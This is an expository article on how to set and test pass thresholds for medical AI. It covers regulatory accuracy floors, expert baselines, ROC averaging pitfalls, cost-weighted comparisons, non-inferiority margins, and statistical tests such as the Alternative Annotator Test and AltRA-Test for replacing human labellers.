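In July, the FDA (2026) cleared a third system, iPredict-DR, as substantially equivalent to IDx-DR. In a trial with 871 patients in the main analysis, it had a sensitivity of 85.6% and a specificity of 91.8% against the majority vote of three graders. The public summary gives no minimum for either figure, but it does give one for consistency. When operators photographed the same eyes again, the software had to give the same answer at least 80% of the time, and it did so more than 90% of the time. An earlier device's results thus served as an unofficial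 floor for accuracy. This makes the standard predictable for developers, but it also means that 2018 performance levels were still enough in 2026, when a competitor had reported a sensitivity of 93% in its own trials.

For skin cancer, the FDA has linked the floor more closely to the harm a missed cancer would do. For a device the FDA authorised in January 2024, Innolitics lists a required sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions with a high potential to spread, unless the developer justifies a lower figure on clinical grounds. The FDA sets no fixed figure for specificity, but the developer must justify the one it reports. Doctors must also be more accurate with the device than without it. In March, the FDA (2026) moved two other types of melanoma-detection device from class III, its strictest category, to class II, where devices must meet conditions written for their type.

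The main advantage of a fixed floor is that everyone knows it in advance, so a developer cannot lower it after seeing the results. It also protects patients when experts perform badly, since matching poor experts would be an easy test. But a floor of 85% may be easier to reach with one reference standard and group of patients than with another. Meeting a floor on sensitivity also does not show that patients end up healthier. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that, of 1,357 AI devices the FDA has authorised, researchers have evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

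### Essay scoring: a floor and a cap

Educational testing has long combined a fixed floor with a comparison to people. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) sets out criteria for letting a machine score essays in real examinations. The machine's agreement with a human grader, measured by correlation and weighted kappa, should be at least 0.70. At a correlation of 0.70, the machine's scores account for about half the variation in the human scores. This agreement should also be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans, a kind of non-inferiority margin (the largest shortfall that still counts as a pass). A third criterion limits the gap between the average machine and human scores to 0.15 standard deviations, because a machine can rank essays well and still mark them all too generously.

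The floor and the cap catch different failures. If two humans agree at 0.85 and the machine agrees with them at 0.72, the machine clears the floor but exceeds the cap on how far it may fall below human agreement. If two humans agree at only 0.55 and the machine reaches 0.60, it does better than a second human but still fails the floor. Failing it can be sensible, because graders who agree so poorly may not be measuring anything worth automating. The organisation should improve the grading guide before looking for a better machine.

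But the floor can also be impossible to reach. Even a perfect grader would fall below it when compared with any one of the psychiatrists who graded chatbot replies. The strongest model on the ELLIPSE essays would narrowly miss it, despite being more accurate than a single human grader. An organisation that uses such a floor should first calculate the agreement ceiling, because if the ceiling is below the floor, no improvement to the model will make it pass.

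### Asking experts to set the mark

Examiners of human candidates often have to choose a pass mark without an obvious number to start from. A common solution is the Angoff method, named after the American psychologist William Angoff, who described it in 1971. It works as follows:

1. A panel of experts agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who is only just good enough to pass.
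2. For each question, every expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly.
3. Adding up an expert's estimates gives that expert's pass mark. For four questions with estimates of 0.95, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60, the mark is 3.2 out of 4, or 80%.
4. The panel's pass mark is the average of its members' marks. Many panels then discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did, and estimate again.

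A hospital could use the method to set a medical chatbot's pass mark by asking experts how often a doctor barely fit to practise unsupervised would handle each message safely. The mark then adjusts to the difficulty of the test, unlike a fixed floor of 85%. However, the estimates are hard to make, and a 1993 evaluation for the US National Academy of Education called the method fundamentally flawed for this reason.

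An AI may solve complicated cases and then fail to recognise an ordinary emergency, whereas a borderline doctor who can manage complicated cases will nearly always manage simple ones. A total score is therefore a fairer summary of what the doctor can do than of what the AI can do. The hospital should set a separate pass mark for cases in which a mistake could kill someone, so that the AI cannot make up for errors in them by doing well on other cases.

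Experts who disagree about cases will probably disagree about the pass mark too. Suppose five experts set pass marks of 78, 80, 82, 84 and 91. The average is 83, with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a different panel of five could easily have averaged 80 or 86. If a chatbot scores 94, it passes by every expert's mark, and the hospital doesn't need to resolve the disagreement. If it scores 85, it passes by four marks and fails by the fifth, and the hospital needs to know why the fifth expert was so demanding.

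That expert may have pictured a better doctor than the others did, in which case the experts should agree on the description and estimate again. Or the expert may have overestimated how well doctors do, which the experts can check against real doctors' results on the same messages. Using the median, here 82, limits the influence of one extreme opinion. But if two experts want 70 and two want 95 because they disagree about how much risk patients should bear, someone with the authority to decide should choose the mark, as with any other dispute about good practice.

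The people affected by an AI's errors can also suggest a pass threshold. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, sent questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. One scenario described a nurse who assesses people with chest pain, correctly referring 84 of 100 patients with an emergency and wrongly referring 66 of 100 without one. Respondents stated the most errors they would accept from an AI doing the same job.

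| | Nurse | AI, according to physicians | AI, according to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| True emergencies referred, out of 100 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Other patients wrongly referred, out of 100 | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups also demanded more from AI than from people in the other two scenarios, which concerned sore throats and heart attacks on electrocardiograms. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, so people with strong opinions about AI may be overrepresented.

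A pass threshold of 100% sensitivity is unworkable because no finite test can prove that software will never miss anyone. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson points out that software could catch every serious illness simply by labelling all patients as ill. The survey's respondents wanted both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, so their answers don't show how many false alarms they would accept to avoid a miss. The survey is still a useful check on developers, who, according to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, currently set most performance targets. It also shows how much a floor depends on the task. For chest pain, respondents accepted the referral of half of all healthy patients, which would have been a clear failure in the IDx-DR trial.

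### Which people to compare the AI with

The hospital can use a human baseline, the measured performance of experts on the same cases, to tell whether patients would do better with the software than with their current readers, which a fixed floor cannot show. A human baseline also adjusts for difficult cases, since these lower the experts' scores as well as the software's.

The result depends on which people the hospital compares the software with. Its three experts are each right on 90% of the photographs, and their majority vote is right on 97.2%. Software that is right on 93% would be more accurate than each expert but less accurate than the panel. The appropriate baseline is whatever the software would replace. If a single expert now reads each photograph, the hospital should compare the software with a typical expert. If three experts vote on every photograph, replacing the vote with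 the software would more than double the errors.

In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said that an AI's error rate must equal that of the best-performing dermatologist. Few patients see the best dermatologist, so this standard could keep out software that would help most patients. The best score in a test is also partly luck. If ten experts each had a true sensitivity of 90% and examined the same 200 diseased eyes, the highest score would average about 93%. A hospital that wants to use the best expert as its baseline should pick that expert on one set of cases and measure them again on another.

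The care patients actually receive can be much worse than an expert's score suggests. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease, measured against the same grading scale that the IDx-DR trial used. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. Even at 73% sensitivity, an examination that half the patients attend would find less than 37% of the disease in a given round. Software in a primary care clinic can reach people who would never have visited a specialist, so it could do a lot of good even with a sensitivity below 85%. This holds only if the patients it refers go to their appointments, which an accuracy test does not measure.

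But the baseline has to count everything the current examination does. IDx-DR looks for only one disease. In the trial, it did not flag six people with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 with other changes that can be early signs of age-related retinal damage. A specialist examining those patients might have noticed these signs.

### Testing experts under normal conditions

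Experts can perform differently in a study than they do at work. Disease is often far more common among study cases than among the patients they normally see, they may lack the patient's history, and their mistakes harm nobody. Some studies also change the task. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, mention tests in which radiologists scored lung nodules on a 100-point scale, although in practice they report only whether a nodule is present. These differences can benefit an AI developer, because a human baseline that is too low makes the software look better.

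One of the largest human baselines comes from PERFORMS, a scheme that the British breast screening service uses to check its staff. Radiology Business reports that Chen and colleagues compared a commercial AI with 552 readers on 120 examinations. The readers averaged 90% sensitivity and 76% specificity. With its operating point set to match them, the AI reached 91% and 77%. The readers made up about 68% of those in the programme and included radiologists, radiographers and breast clinicians, so they were a realistic sample of the people the AI might replace.

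The cases were less realistic, because PERFORMS selects difficult ones and 70 of the 240 breasts had cancer, far more than in a screening population. The figures are therefore a good baseline for that test, but a hospital could not use the 76% as a floor for specificity in ordinary screening, where most mammograms are easier to clear.

Decisions from routine work avoid this artificiality, but each expert has seen different patients, and the hospital may never learn about diseases that everyone missed. A practical compromise is to mix unmarked test cases into the experts' usual work at a rate close to the real one. This needs the experts' general consent and a way to keep invented results out of patients' records.

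### Why average sensitivity and specificity understate experts

Even a well-run study can produce a baseline that is too low, because of the way researchers average the experts' results. Experts of equal skill can have different operating points. A cautious one refers more patients, and so has a higher sensitivity and a lower specificity than a strict one. Consider a new panel with these results:

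| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious expert | 98% | 70% |
| Middle expert | 90% | 90% |
| Strict expert | 70% | 98% |
| Average of the three | 86% | 86% |
| AI | 87% | 87% |

The AI beats the experts' average on both sensitivity and specificity. Under the standard statistical model, however, it is worse than every expert on the panel at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones. The three experts are equally good at this and differ only in how readily they refer. If any of them adjusted their cut-off to match the AI's specificity of 87%, their sensitivity would be about 92%, which is higher than the AI's.

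A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the sensitivity a reader would have at each rate of false alarms. The curve bends because each further gain in sensitivity brings more false alarms than the last. The three experts lie at different points on the same curve, so their average falls below it. An AI's score is not lowered in this way, because it comes from one system at one operating point.

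Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend fitting a single summary ROC curve to all the experts, using methods that medical statisticians already use to combine studies of diagnostic tests. One of the well-known papers they re-analysed was a 2017 study of skin cancer, in which the average of 22 dermatologists lay below the AI's curve, but only four were worse than that average. The area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect reader and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.97 for the dermatologists and 0.94 for the AI. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer also cite a review in which at least 70% of papers comparing AI with people had averaged the people's results in this misleading way.

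The summary curve also shows how imprecise a baseline from only a few experts can be. CheXNet's developers reported that their AI, which detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, scored significantly better than four radiologists. The area under the radiologists' summary curve was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.83, and the AI's 0.77 is well inside that range. The original analysis had allowed for chance in the choice of cases but not in the choice of radiologists.

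Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the experts' results off published charts by eye, so their figures are approximate. Their method also involves guessing the shape of the curve in ranges where no expert works, and the total area under the curve includes those ranges. To set a pass threshold, the hospital should read the experts' sensitivity off the curve at the specificity the software will have in use. If the experts' sensitivity there is 92% and the software's is 87%, the software falls short, whatever the areas under the two curves are.

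### Weighing a missed patient against a false alarm

Often neither the AI nor the experts are better on both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 5% have the disease. The AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, while the experts have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The AI misses five of the 50 patients with the disease and raises 190 false alarms among the other 950 people. The experts miss ten patients and raise 95 false alarms.

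By the IDx-DR floors, both would fail, the AI on specificity and the experts on sensitivity. Somebody still has to read the images, so the clinic needs another way to choose. It can decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, and add up the total loss:

loss = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Loss with the AI | Loss with the experts | Better choice |
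|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 215 | 145 | Experts |
| 10 | 240 | 195 | Experts |
| 19 | 285 | 285 | Equal |
| 20 | 290 | 295 | AI |
| 50 | 440 | 595 | AI |

The AI finds five more patients but raises 95 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra patient. It is the better choice if a miss is worse than 19 false alarms. If a miss counts as 20 false alarms, the AI's lead is so small that one more miss would raise its loss to 310 and make it the worse choice.

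The break-even point depends heavily on how common the disease is. With the same sensitivities and specificities, the break-even point is four false alarms per miss if 20% of patients have the disease and 99 if 1% do. A hospital therefore can't adopt another clinic's verdict without checking that the two see similar patients.

The calculation can also settle some disagreements about values without anyone changing their mind. If one physician thinks a miss is as bad as 30 false alarms and another thinks it is as bad as 200, both should prefer the AI in the 5% clinic. They need to resolve their dispute only if one of them puts the number below 19. It is easier to ask people how many healthy patients they would send to a specialist to find one more who is ill than to ask what sensitivity they want.

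In the retinal example from the first section, the software had two operating points, and the cost of a miss determines which to use. Out of 200 patients who need a specialist and 800 who don't, the counts are:

| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Software at 0.5 | 30 | 40 |
| One of the hospital's experts | 20 | 80 |
| Software at 0.3 | 12 | 120 |

If a miss is less than four times as bad as a false alarm, the software causes the least harm with a cut-off of 0.5. If a miss is more than five times as bad, the software causes the least harm with a cut-off of 0.3. The expert is best only between those two ratios. A hospital that tested the software at 0.5 and believed that a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm would wrongly conclude that its expert was better than the software, when it only needed to lower the cut-off to 0.3.

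The weights should reflect what happens after each error. In diabetic eye screening, a false alarm leads to a specialist's examination, not treatment, as Abràmoff and colleagues note, so the harm is mainly lost time, expense and worry. The harm from a miss varies more. IDx-DR found 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so most of its misses were milder cases that another examination a year later might catch. Counting every miss equally would make the software look more dangerous than it is. The hospital can give severe cases a higher weight, provided it fixes the weights before it sees the results.

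This method's weights can look more exact than they are. Nobody can measure how many unnecessary appointments equal one person's lost sight, and a developer could pick whichever figure favors its product. False alarms can also do more harm as they accumulate, because the first 95 may fit into a specialist's free appointments while the next 95 delay care for people who are already ill. Publishing the break-even point along with the verdict lets readers apply their own weights.

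### Should AI meet a higher standard than people?

Many people think AI should be allowed fewer errors than humans. At a hospital in Copenhagen, an AI for detecting arthritis of the knee misread its first patient, and the team began to wonder how many errors were acceptable. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled the radiology department's staff, including secretaries and administrators. On average, the staff would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from people and 6.8% from AI. These averages leave out one of the 45 respondents, who would have accepted 80% from AI. Including that person narrows the gap, with averages of about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI.

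The staff's standard for AI was stricter than either the AI or human readers had met in earlier tests against experts, where the AI was wrong in 13% of cases and human readers in 10% to 14%. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that people forgive colleagues more easily than machines and fear errors they can't explain. Those feelings can affect whether staff use the software, but they aren't evidence that its mistakes do more harm. A near-perfect score doesn't reassure everyone either. In *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interviews and similar studies, some participants said AI should work "flawlessly", while one researcher reported feeling "filled with doom" when results were very good. That suspicion is healthy, because an easy test or a flawed reference standard can also produce an excellent score.

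A better reason for a higher standard is that software repeats its mistakes. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that a locked algorithm, one that does not change after approval, gives the same result for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. Suppose experts miss 20% of patients at random, and the patients they miss come back next year. After two screenings, the experts will have missed only 4%. An AI that misses 10% of patients because it cannot recognise their form of the disease will miss the same 10% again. The AI therefore detects more patients than the experts after one visit (90% against 80%) but fewer after two (90% against 96%). The real gap after two visits would be smaller, because the disease may become easier to see and experts also repeat some of their mistakes.

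But a higher standard harms patients when the alternative is worse care. Suppose the AI finds 90% of cases and experts find 80%, with equal specificity and no tendency to repeat their misses. At 5% prevalence, rejecting the AI because it falls short of a 95% threshold leaves five more people undiagnosed for every 1,000 screened, or 500 in a service that screens 100,000 people a year. These missed diagnoses are easy to overlook because nobody attributes them to the decision not to use the AI. The harm is greater where there are too few experts. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI does not necessarily need a lower error rate than people if it keeps to reasonable standards and supports understaffed departments.

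The second argument is stronger when the hospital has measured the risks that make AI different, because it can include them in the comparison instead of adding an arbitrary margin. For example, the hospital can include repeated mistakes in the baseline by comparing the software and the experts over two visits. When the hospital cannot measure such a risk, a stricter threshold is a reasonable precaution, but the hospital should say which risk the threshold covers and lower it if later evidence rules that risk out.

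Human involvement can also replace some of the extra accuracy. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit, although accuracy mattered most to them. In the two-visit example, the hospital could use the AI one year and an expert the next. If their mistakes were independent, together they would miss 2% of the patients, fewer than either would miss by handling both visits.

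## Testing whether the AI can take an expert's place

Suppose the hospital wants the software to replace one of its three expert readers. The hospital has to show that its labels would remain about as reliable. The software's score on a single test isn't enough to show this, because a small lead or shortfall may be due to chance.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

A superiority test checks whether the AI is better than the experts. A non-inferiority test checks whether it is worse by no more than a set amount, the non-inferiority margin. An equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than the margin in both directions. In each case the evaluator calculates a confidence interval for the AI's score minus the experts' score and compares it with zero or the margin. With a margin of five percentage points, four possible results would come out like this:

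| 95% confidence interval, in points | Superior | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 to +8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −3 to +3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −4 to −1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −9 to +7 | No | No | No |

In the third row the AI is almost certainly worse than the experts, but it passes because the margin allows it to be slightly worse. In the last row the difference is not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out the AI being nine points worse. People often mistake this kind of result for evidence that the AI is as good as the experts.

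The AI in the first row fails the equivalence test because it may be more than five points better. The same thing happened with GPT-5.5 in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), which checked whether AI models scored the same on 100 medical exam questions after the answer options were shuffled. GPT-5.5 went from 94 right answers to 98. The confidence interval for the improvement ran from one to eight points, so the result failed an equivalence check with a margin of five.

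Equivalence is the right test when a difference in either direction would cause trouble. If a clinic measures a patient's tumour every few months, sometimes with software and sometimes with an expert, a constant difference between the two could look like growth or shrinkage. Non-inferiority is usually more suitable for deciding whether software may replace an expert, since nobody is harmed if the software does better.

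### Justifying the margin

The margin determines how much worse the AI may be, so the hospital should work out what that margin means for patients. If 5% of 1,000 people screened have a disease, a five-point loss of sensitivity means two or three more missed patients, and a five-point loss of specificity means about 48 more false alarms. The hospital therefore needs to justify each margin separately, and they need not be equal.

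The hospital should also consider what it would gain by accepting a lower sensitivity. An expert with a sensitivity of 90% would find 45 of the 50 patients, while software with a sensitivity of 85% would find 42 or 43. If the software let the clinic screen at least 6% more people, it would find at least as many patients as the expert. If the hospital expects no such gain, it has little reason to accept any margin.

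The same margin also allows a larger relative increase in misses when experts are very good. A five-point margin lets the software miss 1.5 times as many patients as experts who miss 10%, but 3.5 times as many as experts who miss 2%. Losses can also accumulate if the hospital tests each new version only against the last one. If three replacements each lowered sensitivity by five points, it would end up 15 points lower even though every version had passed. The hospital can prevent this by comparing each version with the original human baseline.

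### A five-point margin in an emergency department

*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a five-point margin for both sensitivity and specificity. The study, at a hospital in Busan, South Korea, tested software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment to reopen a blocked artery. On alternate days the software ran in the background, and doctors recorded their own readings before they could see its output. The reference standard was the majority opinion of five emergency specialists.

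| | Doctors | AI | Published lower limit for AI minus doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks found, out of 60 | 41 (68.3%) | 58 (96.7%) | −2.5 points |
| Other ECGs correctly cleared, out of 58 | 49 (84.5%) | 44 (75.9%) | −10.7 points |

The AI passed on sensitivity because its lower limit of −2.5 is above −5, and failed on specificity because its lower limit of −10.7 is below −5. One table in the article marks specificity as "Confirmed", but the text correctly reports that it failed. However, the published limits don't match the counts. Since the AI and the doctors read the same ECGs, a lead of 17 out of 60 implies a lower limit for sensitivity of about +15 points or higher, so the AI would still pass and would also be superior. For specificity, the counts imply a lower limit of about −16 points or worse, so the AI would still fail.

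Choi and colleagues set the margin in advance, so they couldn't adjust it to fit the results, but they give no reason for choosing five points. In an emergency department where 5% of these patients were having such a heart attack, the AI would find about 14 more heart attacks per 1,000 patients than the doctors and raise about 82 more false alarms, or about six for each extra heart attack found. Many hospitals would accept this, since a missed heart attack can be fatal and a false alarm mainly takes up a team's time. The AI might therefore have passed under a rule that weighed the two errors against each other. These estimates rest on only 118 ECGs, though, so the true ratio of false alarms to extra heart attacks found could be quite different.

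### Comparing disagreements instead of scores

The ECG study needed a reference standard. If experts disagree too much to provide one, evaluators can instead check whether the AI's judgments differ from the experts' judgments more than the experts' judgments differ from one another.

The statistician Nancy Obuchowski developed a test of this kind to find out whether a new imaging method is interchangeable with an existing one. Hu, Sahiner and colleagues, in *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance*, give her index for measurements. Applied to an AI, it is:

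index = average squared difference between the AI and an expert − average squared difference between two experts

Suppose experts measure tumours with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2 mm. The average squared difference between two experts is 4 + 4, or 8. If an AI's random errors have a standard deviation of 1 mm, its average squared difference from an expert is 1 + 4, or 5. Its index is 5 − 8, or −3, which means it agrees with an expert more closely than another expert would. If the AI also measures every tumour 3 mm too large, that adds 9, and the index rises to +6. But the index would also be +6 if the AI were right on average and every expert measured 3 mm too small. The index shows whether the AI and the experts are interchangeable, but not which of them is right.

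*Discrepancy Ratio* (Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, 2020) introduced a similar comparison, the discrepancy ratio, which scores a model against experts while allowing for how much the experts disagree with each other. *Learn2Agree* (2021) uses a related ratio, the model's average agreement with the experts divided by the experts' average agreement with each other. A ratio above 1 means the model did better than the average expert. Software that is right on 93% of the hospital's photographs would agree with each expert on 84.4% of them, while the experts agree with each other on 82%, so the ratio based on raw agreement would be 1.03.

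Daks and colleagues report that their models exceeded even the best experts on two medical imaging tasks. But as shown earlier, a model can also do this by consistently following the panel's prevailing view. A ratio needs a confidence interval before anyone can use it in a pass rule.

Hu and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, adapted Obuchowski's index for AI systems that outline tumours or organs. They use the Dice coefficient to measure how much two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. For each image, they subtract the AI's average overlap with the experts from the experts' average overlap with each other. They then average these differences across images and calculate a confidence interval. In an example with 124 lung images and four radiologists, the radiologists' outlines had an average overlap of 0.76 with one another and 0.69 with the AI's. The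 interval for the difference ran from 0.06 to 0.09, so the AI was not interchangeable with the radiologists.

Their test is for any difference, with no margin, so an AI could avoid failing it because the study was small. With only four similar images, the interval in the lung example would have been more than five times as wide and included zero. Hu and colleagues warn that such a result does not mean the AI and the experts are the same. A hospital that uses this method to approve software should therefore add a margin and require the whole interval to stay within it. Hu and colleagues also warn against choosing experts with identical training to make the panel more consistent, because that level of agreement is unrealistic in ordinary practice.

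### The Alternative Annotator Test

Researchers who use language models to label text face the same question as the hospital. In January 2025, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a replacement test, which is a statistical test of whether an AI can stand in for one human labeller. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 cases. With the hospital's experts A, B and C, it works as follows:

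1. Leave out expert A. For each photograph, count how many of the remaining experts A agrees with and how many the software agrees with.
2. Whichever agrees with more of them wins that photograph. If they agree with equally many, it is a tie.
3. Subtract the share of photographs the software won from the share A won. The software beats A if this difference is significantly smaller than the margin.
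4. Repeat the comparison with B left out, then with C left out, and correct for having run three tests.
5. The software passes if it beats at least half of the experts.

Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.1 when the labellers are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts. They reason that expert labels cost more, so replacing them saves more money. This may suit a research team with a limited budget, but missing a patient is just as serious when the expert charges more.

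A margin of 0.2 is very generous for the hospital. If the experts are each right on a share p of the photographs, the software is right on a share q, and all errors are independent, the expected difference in step 3 is:

expert's lead = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

For software that is right on 75% of photographs, the lead is 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.12. On 1,000 photographs it would almost certainly pass, although it would make 250 mistakes and each expert would make 100. With enough photographs, any software that is right more than 65% of the time would pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the AI to beat more of the experts when the stakes are high, but this software would probably beat all three, so the hospital would need a much smaller margin.

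Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten data sets. On nine of the data sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The results often depended on the exact question. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed on questions about colour, such as how many colours a lesion had, but struggled to judge whether its shape was asymmetrical. A model can therefore pass overall and still fail on one part of the job.

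### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label many of the same cases. Large labelling projects often divide the work among hundreds of people, each of whom sees only a few cases. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a version for such projects. It only requires at least three human labels per case and does not use the labellers' identities. The procedure is:

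1. Draw a random sample of cases, as many as there are in the data set, putting each case back after drawing it. Some cases will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each case drawn, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of this all-human panel and replace one of the three labels, chosen at random, with the AI's.
4. Calculate the reliability of both panels, normally with Krippendorff's alpha.
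5. Subtract the all-human panel's alpha from the mixed panel's alpha and add the margin.
6. Repeat these steps several hundred times. The AI passes if the result is above zero in about 95% of the repetitions.

The margin is a share of the disagreement among the human labellers:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the all-human panel)

If alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04. The mixed panel's alpha must then stay above 0.56, allowing for chance.

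| Alpha of the all-human panel | Disagreement | Margin | Mixed panel must stay above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

For panels that don't have three labels, the evaluator multiplies the margin by three and divides by the number of labels per panel. With six labels and an alpha of 0.60, the margin would fall to 0.02, because one AI label among six has less effect than one among three.

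The hospital's experts have an alpha of about 0.53, which gives a margin of 0.047. If errors are independent and the software is equally accurate on diseased and healthy eyes, it could pass with an accuracy above about 86%, given enough photographs. This is far stricter than the 65% the earlier test would allow with its margin for experts. But the software could still make up to 40% more mistakes than an expert, because the 10% in the formula limits the increase in the whole panel's disagreement, and the software supplies only a third of the labels.

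A pass supports replacing only one of the three experts. If the hospital replaced one expert with software that is right on 86% of photographs, the majority vote would be wrong on about 35 photographs in 1,000, compared with 28 before. If the hospital replaced the whole panel with the software, 140 in 1,000 would be labeled wrongly.

Omar and colleagues used simulations with known right answers to help choose a margin of 10%. With 200 cases and four possible labels, 98% of the simulated models that were more accurate than the humans passed, as did about 1% of those that were less accurate. At a margin of about 13.5%, 5% of the less accurate models would have passed. This is a better justification than most margins have, but it concerns labelling errors in general, and the hospital would still need to decide how many extra mistakes are acceptable for its patients. The simulations also compared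 models and humans whose noise levels differed by at least ten percentage points, so they don't show how often a slightly worse model would pass.

The researchers then tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every type of data, which left 201 pairs of a model and a data set. With the default prompt, which asked the model to reason before it answered, the model passed in 71 pairs (35%). Counting the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair raised the number to 95 (47%). The second figure probably somewhat overestimates how often a model would pass on new cases, because each extra prompt gives it another chance to pass by luck. To avoid this, a hospital should choose the prompt on one set of cases and run the test on another.

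Success depended heavily on the task. Every model passed when working out how many stars a restaurant reviewer had given, but none passed when grading how lonely a writer was. Human labellers had an alpha of 0.90 on the loneliness task, and adding the best model's labels reduced it to 0.61. In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, the panel that included the model was more consistent than the all-human one.

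One data set, made up of small photographs of everyday objects, had independent right answers, which made it possible to check the test itself. People labelled the photographs correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

About 100 cases were often enough. Models that passed with 300 cases typically needed only about 110 to pass. In the simulations, 88% of the better models passed with 100 cases and 98% with 200. Tasks with only two possible labels, such as the hospital's choice between "refer" and "do not refer", need more cases. On those tasks, only 82% of the better models passed with 200.

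Omar and colleagues also tried an equivalence version of the test. With the margin still at 10%, the share of better models that passed fell from 98.4% to 3.0%, because most of them made the panel too consistent. They recommend this version only for studies where the variety of human opinion matters.

### Shared errors, weak agreement and minority views

None of these tests can detect mistakes that the AI shares with the experts. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal AI under their test always gives the experts' majority answer, even when it is wrong. In the earlier example where all the experts had learned the same mistaken rule, the model that copied the rule would also pass AltRA-Test, and the perfect model could fail.

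AltRA-Test performed well in a simulation of a milder problem, in which people who made a mistake tended to choose the same wrong label. When the AI did not share this tendency, only 2% of the worse models passed AltRA-Test, compared with 18% under the Alternative Annotator Test with a margin of 0.1. But 9% of the better models failed. The simulated people were still right more often than not on every kind of case, so this result does not show that AltRA-Test protects against a rule that is consistently wrong.

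A pass also means little when experts barely agree. The margin in AltRA-Test grows with their disagreement, until even an AI that labels at random can pass. In simulations, random labels never passed when the humans' alpha was above 0.1, but they passed 6% to 12% of the time when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The psychiatrists who graded chatbot replies had a negative alpha for boundaries and disclaimers, so a pass on that scale would be no evidence that an AI could replace them.

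Finally, an AI can pass while ignoring a minority of the experts. If seven out of ten physicians would send a patient with mild chest tightness to hospital and three would ask more questions first, an AI that always sides with the seven agrees well with the panel overall. In simulations with two such groups, models that followed the larger group usually passed, while models that followed the smaller group rarely passed when it was heavily outnumbered, even if they represented its views accurately.

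Omar and colleagues propose running the test separately within each group, using only the human labels from its members. They tried this on 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, dividing the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when everyone's labels were pooled, but only one, Google's Gemma-3-12B, passed in every group. Two others failed only in the group of 22 Latinx raters, and the fourth failed in three groups.

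All these failures were narrow, and a model that has to pass 13 tests is more likely to fail one by chance. The failures are a reason to collect more labels from those groups before concluding that the models misrepresent them. The method also needs at least three labels per case from each group, so a hospital with three experts cannot use it. A medical society with dozens of members could use it to compare schools of thought if it recorded each expert's school.

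### AI graders of medical answers

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers because human grading is slow and expensive. An AI grader that is too lenient can pass an unsafe chatbot, so developers need to test the grader against experts.

In the July 2026 study cited earlier, Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A good answer would acknowledge that information was missing or ask for it, and a bad one would give confident advice anyway. Four models answered, and the same four graded all the answers. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, a physician, graded 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written each one or how the AI graders had marked it.

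| Grader | Answers judged appropriate | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Kappa with the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% | – | 0.47 |
| More lenient clinician | 70% | 0.47 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
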